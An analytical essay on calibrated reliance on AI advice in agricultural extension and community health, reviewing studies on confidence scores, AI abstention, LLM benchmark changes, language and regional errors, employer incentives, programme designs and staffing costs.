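### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and unlike a general warning, it can differ from one answer to the next. Researchers call a score calibrated if answers marked 70% are right 70% of the time. A calibrated score does not guarantee calibrated reliance by the person reading it. If an AI is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70%, its score is perfectly calibrated but does not help the user decide which answers to reject.

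People's own estimates can improve in the same limited way. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised identifying blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell, while seeing an AI's probabilities. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were worse calibrated than those shown to others. This group's own probabilities became better calibrated, but their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved little, if at all, compared with the others'.

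*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result for decisions with AI advice. Confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy, but their decisions did not improve, because they could not tell which answers with the same score were right. A score can still help if right answers generally score higher than wrong ones and people act on the difference.

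People can learn from experience what an AI's confidence score means. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct, using only its stated confidence. Their predictions improved even when the AI was overconfident, and even when high confidence meant that an answer was more likely to be wrong. A course could have workers guess whether each of several dozen answers is right, then tell them whether it was. Farmers and health workers rarely get such clear feedback in their ordinary work.

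A display can also look informative when it isn't. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed. Participants still took agreement as a sign that the AI was right and followed it more, while disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations similarly raised the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice they rejected.

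Agreement between the three LLMs behind the physicians' traffic light was presumably a better sign, because it could expose an error the researchers inserted. Before a service adds such a signal, it should check on its own past cases that green answers are right more often than red ones. It should also remind workers to pass the signal to clients, as the red letters did in the forecast experiment.

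### An AI that declines to answer

A developer can also have the AI decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, an AI gave 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 were right. Suppose it now declines to answer 15 of the questions, 10 of which it would have got wrong. A user who follows everything will act on 10 wrong pieces of advice instead of 20, and will miss 5 right ones. She needs no training for this, and her discernment for the advice she receives is still 0. When she ignored half the advice at random, she also followed only 10 wrong pieces, but she missed 40 right ones.

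This works only if people still listen when the AI does answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two questions it replied "No advice available." The other group received advice every time. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two questions, where both received advice.

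| How people rated their own financial skills | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

The self-rated experts were more receptive to the AI's advice when it sometimes declined to answer. The others were slightly less receptive, though that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own opinion, and that an AI that advises less often spares them some of that effort. The officers in Nairobi who ignored so many correct alerts might have followed more of them if they had received fewer alerts overall.

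The AI gave no wrong advice, so the experiment does not show that people became better at rejecting it. The AI's refusals were also random, so they did not indicate how good its other answers were. The confident users still became more receptive. If a developer advertised a selective AI whose remaining answers were no more accurate, those users might follow more of its mistakes.

The results also suggest caution with less experienced workers. A village volunteer who gets no answer about a sick child still has to act, and she has little training to guide her. An AI that declines to answer her should also name the clinic or supervisor to contact.

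### Teaching farmers about risk in Nigeria

A trial in northern Nigeria is testing whether farmers make better decisions when an AI explains how uncertain its advice is. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, registered it for 240 villages and 1,680 maize-growing households. Every farmer in the study can use a chatbot in the local language through the messaging app Telegram. The researchers randomly assigned 60 villages to each of four versions:

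- The chatbot recommends a type, amount and timing of fertiliser, forecasts rain and gives a single figure for the expected return.
- The chatbot also explains how harvests and prices vary, and what the farmer could earn in different scenarios.
- Farmers have the chatbot that explains risk, and watch a short video about risk and the questions they can ask.
- Farmers have the chatbot that explains risk, and play a game in which they invest in fertiliser, see what they earn and receive encouragement to ask the chatbot about their chances.

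In the earlier fertiliser example, a chatbot that gives one figure would tell the farmer to expect 128 shillings back for the 100 she spends. One that also explains risk would add that she will lose 60 shillings about one season in five. If such a loss would mean selling a goat or taking a child out of school, she may be right to buy less, even though the advice is sound on average.

The comparison between the first two versions is the most useful for extension services. Unlike the experiments in Bihar and Tanzania, this trial varies how much the adviser admits about the limits of the advice. It also measures farmers' trust and their spending on fertiliser, so it could show whether honesty about risk reduces an adviser's influence. Comparing the video with the game will show whether farmers learn more from practice than from an explanation, since the researchers tried to give both groups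 similar exposure to information about risk.

The trial will be harder to interpret as a test of calibrated reliance. The registration does not list the accuracy of the chatbot's answers as an outcome. The researchers will measure yields and profits, but the trial ends in December 2027, so it can cover at most two main growing seasons, and farmers in the same region share much of their weather. Those who bought more fertiliser will seem to have judged well if the rains are good and badly if the rains fail. The researchers could avoid this problem by estimating what each purchase would earn on average over many years of local weather. They also plan to measure how well farmers understand risk, which would show whether those who learned the most from the chatbot made different choices.

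## Does the evidence on extension workers carry over to AI?

Most of the evidence on extension workers concerns seed, fertiliser, pest control and malaria tests. Anyone who uses it as a guide to AI advice has to argue that the cases are alike. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trained intermediaries have shaped how people use new technology.
2. AI advice is a new technology of the same kind.
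3. So trained intermediaries can produce calibrated reliance on AI advice.

The first step is well supported, but influencing people is not the same as improving their discernment. Rewarded peer farmers in Malawi increased composting more than pit planting, although there was less evidence that composting raised yields. The leaf colour chart in Bangladesh and the malaria workshops in Tanzania are better precedents, because people cut back mainly where the fertiliser or the drug did little good. In both projects, though, the tool stayed the same from start to finish, and researchers knew how well it worked. So the argument depends mostly on whether AI advice really is "of the same kind". That requires at least five things:

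- Clients get AI advice through a trained person.
- What the worker teaches about the AI stays true long enough to be worth teaching.
- The AI's limits fit into a rule that a person can remember and apply.
- The worker or the client can find out when the advice was wrong.
- The worker's employer wants clients to know the limits.

If each of these had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. In practice, each is true of some services but not others.

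### Does the advice come through a trained person?

The evidence on extension workers often carries over to AI at present, because most current AI advisory services in farming have extension agents or agronomists check the answers before farmers see them, according to a World Bank article republished by eTrade for all. Many farmers would also struggle to use these services on their own. Fewer than 10% of farmers in many sub-Saharan African countries use any digital farming technology, according to the same article. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI tools in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a survey of more than 800 users, a third said the information was not easy to understand. Since 30% of those surveyed had some higher education, ordinary farmers would probably find it harder.

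But direct advice is growing quickly. FarmerChat has more than a million users, and Lesotho's government is building a chatbot for farmers, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Lesotho Developing AI Chatbot to Advise Farmers*. Some developers want to remove the intermediary. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) lists dependence on human intermediaries among the problems its chatbot overcomes. Many farmers have no intermediary in the first place. In India, government officers are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare, according to Pethe.

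Health care is different, because a mother can ask a chatbot about her child's fever but still needs the health worker for the malaria test and the drug. In farming, the worker's main role may be to introduce the app. Digital Green has relied on extension agents to bring farmers onto its service, and Rural 21 reports that women and people new to smartphones may need help before they can use it alone. An agent can teach a farmer about the app's limits when he installs it, but he won't be there when it later gives her a wrong answer, so she has to remember the lesson and apply it herself.

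### How long does a lesson about AI stay true?

The malaria test that Tanzanian clinicians learned to use was much the same a year later, but LLMs change faster. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 LLMs between July and October 2026 on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidised drug or a funded vaccine. In July, the plausible range for the best model's score lay entirely below the 90% pass mark, and Epstein concluded that the leading models failed. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had scored 92.7%, with a plausible range of 87 to 96%, and Epstein withdrew the conclusion. Training materials that cited the July result would have been out of date within two months.

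Newer versions are not always better either. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max scored 65% in July and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57% in September, though the drop could be chance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no general way to predict which answers an update will make worse. Its evidence comes partly from programming problems, but a clinic that switches models faces the same difficulty.

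A model may even change without a new name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a GPT-4o experiment that found a strong effect in May and none in June, with the same procedure and the same dated version of the model. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update. Since the June result was exactly zero in all eight runs, a software fault also seems possible.

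Some lessons last much longer, however, such as giving the model the text of the relevant rule. Epstein asked each question twice, once alone and once with that text. In 86% of the 791 failures this comparison covers, the model corrected its wrong answer once it had the text. The share was at least 72% for every model, weak or strong. On one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong without the text, and 25 of them gave the old rule. All 28 were right once they had the text.

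Teaching people that "this app is wrong one time in five" soon went out of date, but teaching them to check its answers against the current national guideline was good advice for every model Epstein tested. Extension services should therefore teach the check and put the error rate somewhere they can update it, such as a notice in the app.

The check still becomes less worthwhile as models improve. If it takes three minutes and one answer in five is wrong, a worker spends an average of 15 minutes checking for each mistake she catches. If one answer in 14 is wrong, she spends 42 minutes, and she might do more good by seeing another patient. Someone has to tell her when to start checking only high-risk answers. That may not happen, because extension staff get little or no training after they start work (Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, *Grounding AI in practice*).

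### Can the limits be put as a rule?

A rice farmer can see that a leaf is dark green. A health worker needs an equally visible sign that an LLM's answer is doubtful. The obvious candidates are the language, the place, the wording and the topic.

The language of a question is a poor guide to how far to rely on an LLM's answer. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores for two older LLMs on 30 health questions in several languages. The table leaves out English because an LLM graded the English answers, while medical experts graded the rest.

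| Language | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Japanese | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Yoruba | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.66 |

A worker can't assume that an LLM will do worse in African languages. DeepSeek did worse in Yoruba, but Gemini did much better in Swahili than in French. Different experts graded each language, so some of the variation may come from how strict they were. Translation quality can also vary by language. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT translated hospital discharge instructions into Spanish and Portuguese about as well as professionals, but made more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

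Speech recognition and translation software can make stranger mistakes. Collis and colleagues found that one Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" reached the LLM as "mosquitoes", and that translation software turned some spellings of "paddy" into "money". In Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, developers built good speech recognition, but connecting it to translation software lost much of the meaning, perhaps because the two systems handled accent marks differently. A farmer can't predict these errors, but she can often spot them if the app reads her question back before answering.

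Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) warn in *AgriRegion* that an LLM's advice can be sound in one region and disastrous in another, because soil, climate and regulations differ. On one of Epstein's questions, about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, 8 of the 28 models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) cites research in which medical LLMs recommended Western treatments by default where African health systems would prescribe something else. Whether those recommendations are errors depends on which treatment works better.

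The agronomists who worked with Collis and colleagues rated several LLMs' answers to farming questions in English very highly, with no significant differences between models. But they found it hard to write questions that had one right answer everywhere, because the answer usually depended on what had grown on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer had already applied and what she could afford. Koo's *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* describes a similar problem in an early test of ChatGPT on weeds in Nigerian cassava, where the answers were accurate but too general or too expensive to follow. Extension workers can at least teach farmers to tell the app their crop, its age, what they have applied and what they can spend.

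Rewording a question can also change the answer. In July, Epstein reworded 15 questions for ten models, which gave consistent answers 67% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. These figures come from a side experiment that others can't reproduce from the benchmark's code. A worker could still ask an important question twice in different words and look it up if the answers differ. Two matching answers prove little, though, since all 28 models were wrong about the vaccine.

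The remaining option is to choose which answers to check by topic. Averaged over all 28 models, Epstein's results were worst for questions about drug subsidies (56% right) and billing (65%), and best for immunisation and screening (88%). If a clinic's staff looked up every answer about subsidies or billing, they would check 56% of the answers and catch 73% of those that weren't right, which is only a little better than checking at random. The rule would work better with GPT-6 Astra Pro, because subsidies accounted for 24 of the 137 scored questions but half of the model's ten failures. However, a rule tailored to one model again raises the problem of changing models, and Epstein adds that clinicians rarely know which model their software uses.

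So people can learn useful rules about AI advice, but none as good as the leaf colour chart. The rules help people catch some kinds of error much better than others, and even a worker who follows them faithfully should expect mistakes.

### Can anyone find out that the advice was wrong?

A farmer can't learn much from one harvest, as the urea example showed, and many farmers never try the advice. Among users in Kenya and Bihar who had not acted on the AI's advice, half said they couldn't get the inputs or lacked the money, so they didn't learn whether the advice worked.

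An extension service can learn faster than any one farmer. In the urea example, bad advice reduced the harvest by about 700 kilograms of maize per hectare, while harvests varied by about 1,000 kilograms for other reasons. If a service compares 50 farmers who followed a recommendation with 50 similar farmers nearby who didn't, the margin of error is about 400 kilograms, small enough for the service to detect the loss. The comparison works only if the two groups are similar and the service records who followed the recommendation.

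A health worker can check the AI's advice against a guideline if she has the current one. Epstein's answer key had the wrong duration for preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever because it relied on a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had replaced. The benchmark initially marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer and 8 right for giving the old one. A health worker with a ten-year-old manual would make the same mistake and conclude that the AI was unreliable when its advice was more current than her manual.

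Asking the LLM whether its advice is current may not help. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that some models accept both a current medical statement and the outdated one it replaced. Short answers also make advice harder to check. In *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia point out that farmers prefer simple advice, but that when an app leaves out its reasons, they can only trust it blindly or ignore it.

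It is therefore reasonable to expect the service to find out when the AI is wrong, but much less reasonable to expect it of a farmer or a volunteer working alone.

### Does the employer want clients to know?

Some employers have good reasons to want accurate answers from AI. Epstein notes that a wrong answer can cost a clinic money or get a clinician into trouble with regulators. *Asking the right questions*, by Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju, reports an April 2025 discussion among 20 people working on AI for farm advice. They concluded that farmers want to know who is behind a tool and what it can't do, so a service that is honest about both might win more trust.

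Advisers who earn from sales have the opposite incentive, and AI is reaching them too. *Can AI help agricultural sales reps earn farmers' trust?* (Holmes, 2026) describes Caspario, a French start-up whose software helps farm suppliers' sales staff tailor their recommendations to farmers. Better information may well improve their advice, but the supplier has little reason to train its staff to tell a farmer when the software recommends a product the farmer doesn't need.

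Public employers can also have awkward incentives. Davis and colleagues mention extension services linked to voting. *From Pilots to Proof* (Sirsikar, Mohan and Pradhan, 2026) describes a panel in Bangalore in June 2026 whose chair said the real question was whether India was adopting AI in agriculture fast enough. An agency that has to show rapid adoption will count users, and a worker who tells farmers when not to use the app lowers that count. Other speakers wanted services to measure whether farmers made better decisions, and by that measure the same worker would be doing her job well.

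### What extension researchers and practitioners want

Few people in extension want to replace the worker altogether. They disagree about what she is for.

Singh and colleagues argue for using a chatbot to advise farmers directly. Extension agents in Kenya have too many farmers to visit, and text messages and videos reach more people but depend on material prepared in advance. A chatbot can answer whatever the farmer asks, at any hour. They report that their chatbot successfully answered more than 75% of queries, though some of those answers may have been wrong.

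High, Singh and Nemes (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, studied the same chatbot and were more doubtful. They see extension mainly as support for learning. They think the chatbot widens access but tends to give one-way advice to individuals, and will reach its potential only as part of groups and institutions that farmers already trust. They want farmers to question the assumptions behind advice as well as the advice itself. For example, a farmer might ask a chatbot which insecticide to buy when the better question is whether she needs one.

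That view has an advantage for calibrated reliance because a worker who helps farmers test advice doesn't need to know where this month's model fails. She could have a group try the AI's recommendation on one strip of land and their usual practice on another, as the farmer field schools did. But the field schools were expensive and hard to run well on a national scale, and this approach has the same drawback.

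Most others want to combine AI with extension workers. Davis and colleagues, who held discussions with about 30 field officers from seven African countries, favour a hybrid of AI and traditional extension. The officers described asking follow-up questions to work out what a farmer really needs, which many AI tools do badly. Speakers in Bangalore called AI a "co-pilot" for extension workers, and one called delivery through workers and farmer groups a precondition for success. IFPRI and a forum of African advisory services are holding design workshops in Kenya, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda (IFPRI, 2026).

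They also differ on how much people need to know about AI. A columnist in AgriNews' *Extension Notebook* (2026) writes that farmers needn't become computer scientists to benefit from AI. Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues agree that nobody needs to code, but they want farmers to know that a general chatbot was not trained on their farm data, that it can sound confident when it is wrong, and that they should compare its advice with local conditions. In the United States, Kirkpatrick, in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Agriculture*, expects extension agents to play a critical part in whether the farming industry accepts or rejects AI. Calibrated reliance requires accepting some of AI's answers and rejecting others.

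These are mostly opinions from people who work in extension or build the tools, and none of them has tested whether the arrangement they prefer improves discernment.

### Three ways to design a programme

A service could teach its workers about AI's limits, build the warnings into the tool, or do both and check what clients hear. Each design rests on different assumptions.

| | Teach the worker | Build the warning into the tool | Do both and audit |
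|---|---|---|---|
| Must clients meet AI through a trained person? | Yes | No | No, but those who do get more help |
| What happens when the model changes? | Workers need new training | The developer changes the warning | The audit shows which lessons are out of date |
| What kind of rule will work? | One a person can remember | A complicated one, if software can apply it | Either |
| Who has to find the errors? | The worker or client | The developer | The auditor |
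| Who has to want the limits known? | The employer | The developer | Whoever pays for the audit |

Teaching the worker is the most demanding design because it needs all five assumptions to hold. It is suited to a clinic with a stable tool, a current guideline on the wall and a supervisor who visits, but very poorly suited to a farmer who downloads an app by herself.

Building safety into the tool avoids several of these problems. The best results come from giving the AI the right information before it answers. When given the exact rule, every model Epstein tested scored at least 90% on the questions used for that comparison. A real product might find an old rule or the wrong one, which the benchmark didn't test. Digital Green reports in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) that a small model trained on expert-checked facts about farming in Bihar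 was at least as accurate as much more expensive ones. In Nigeria, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues improved a model's answers on maternal health by 4.9% with extra training, but they warn in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) that poor training data can make a model worse.

It is harder to make the tool withhold an answer when it should. On five vaccine questions where the Australian guideline makes no recommendation, the models made one anyway 82% of the time. A developer could instead list the risky topics in advance. The group that Jones-Garcia and colleagues describe would have the tool pass questions about pesticide doses, disease outbreaks, loans and complex diagnoses to a human adviser. Confidence signals might also help if they differ between right and wrong answers.

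A service can use an audit to find out whether any of this reaches the client. It would draw a random sample of conversations, have an agronomist or clinician judge whether each AI answer was right for that client, and then call the client to ask what she heard and what she did. It could then calculate her discernment. Discernment can be close to zero even when people report that the AI helps, as it was among the workers in Kano. Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues similarly argue in *Beyond the model* for evaluating the model, how people use it and the organisation around it. In one test, the non-profit Precision Development (PxD) found that farmers couldn't easily find the button for changing the language, which a score for the model's accuracy would not have revealed. PxD's *Evaluating AI for Learning* sets out a framework for testing the model, the user's experience and the whole system.

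### Staffing and cost

Davis and colleagues put the recommended ratio at one extension worker for about 500 farmers, but the actual ratio in many countries is closer to one for 5,000. Suppose a worker spends 200 days a year in the field, speaks with 10 farmers a day, and receives training about AI that costs $100 a year.

| | 500 farmers per worker | 5,000 farmers per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with each farmer | 4 a year | 1 every 2½ years |
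| Cost of training per farmer | 20 cents a year | 2 cents a year |
| Questions the AI passes to the worker | 250 a year | 2,500 a year |

The last row assumes that each farmer asks the AI 10 questions a year and that it passes 5% of them on to the worker. Training costs least per farmer where workers are scarcest, but only because the cost is spread over thousands of farmers who will hardly ever see the worker. Workers there also couldn't handle all the risky questions passed to them, since each would receive 2,500 a year and have time for only 2,000 conversations. A service with so few workers would need a telephone line with a few specialists, or a much shorter list of topics for the AI to pass on.

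A large service can afford the audit. If each case costs $10 to judge and follow up, 400 cases cost $4,000 a year, and they are enough to estimate the share of clients who heard a warning, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. For a service with 100,000 farmers, the audit would cost 4 cents per farmer a year, compared with the World Bank's figure of about $1.50 for AI-assisted advice. For a pilot with 2,000 farmers, it would cost $2 per farmer, more than the advice itself, so small projects would do better to share an auditor.

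According to the World Bank, most of that $1.50 already goes on indirect costs such as registering farmers and getting them to adopt the service, so services could use some of the same contact for teaching. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that showing farmers videos cut the cost of getting one farmer to adopt a practice from $35 to $3.50, but a service shouldn't count that as a saving if the practice loses money on the farmer's land.
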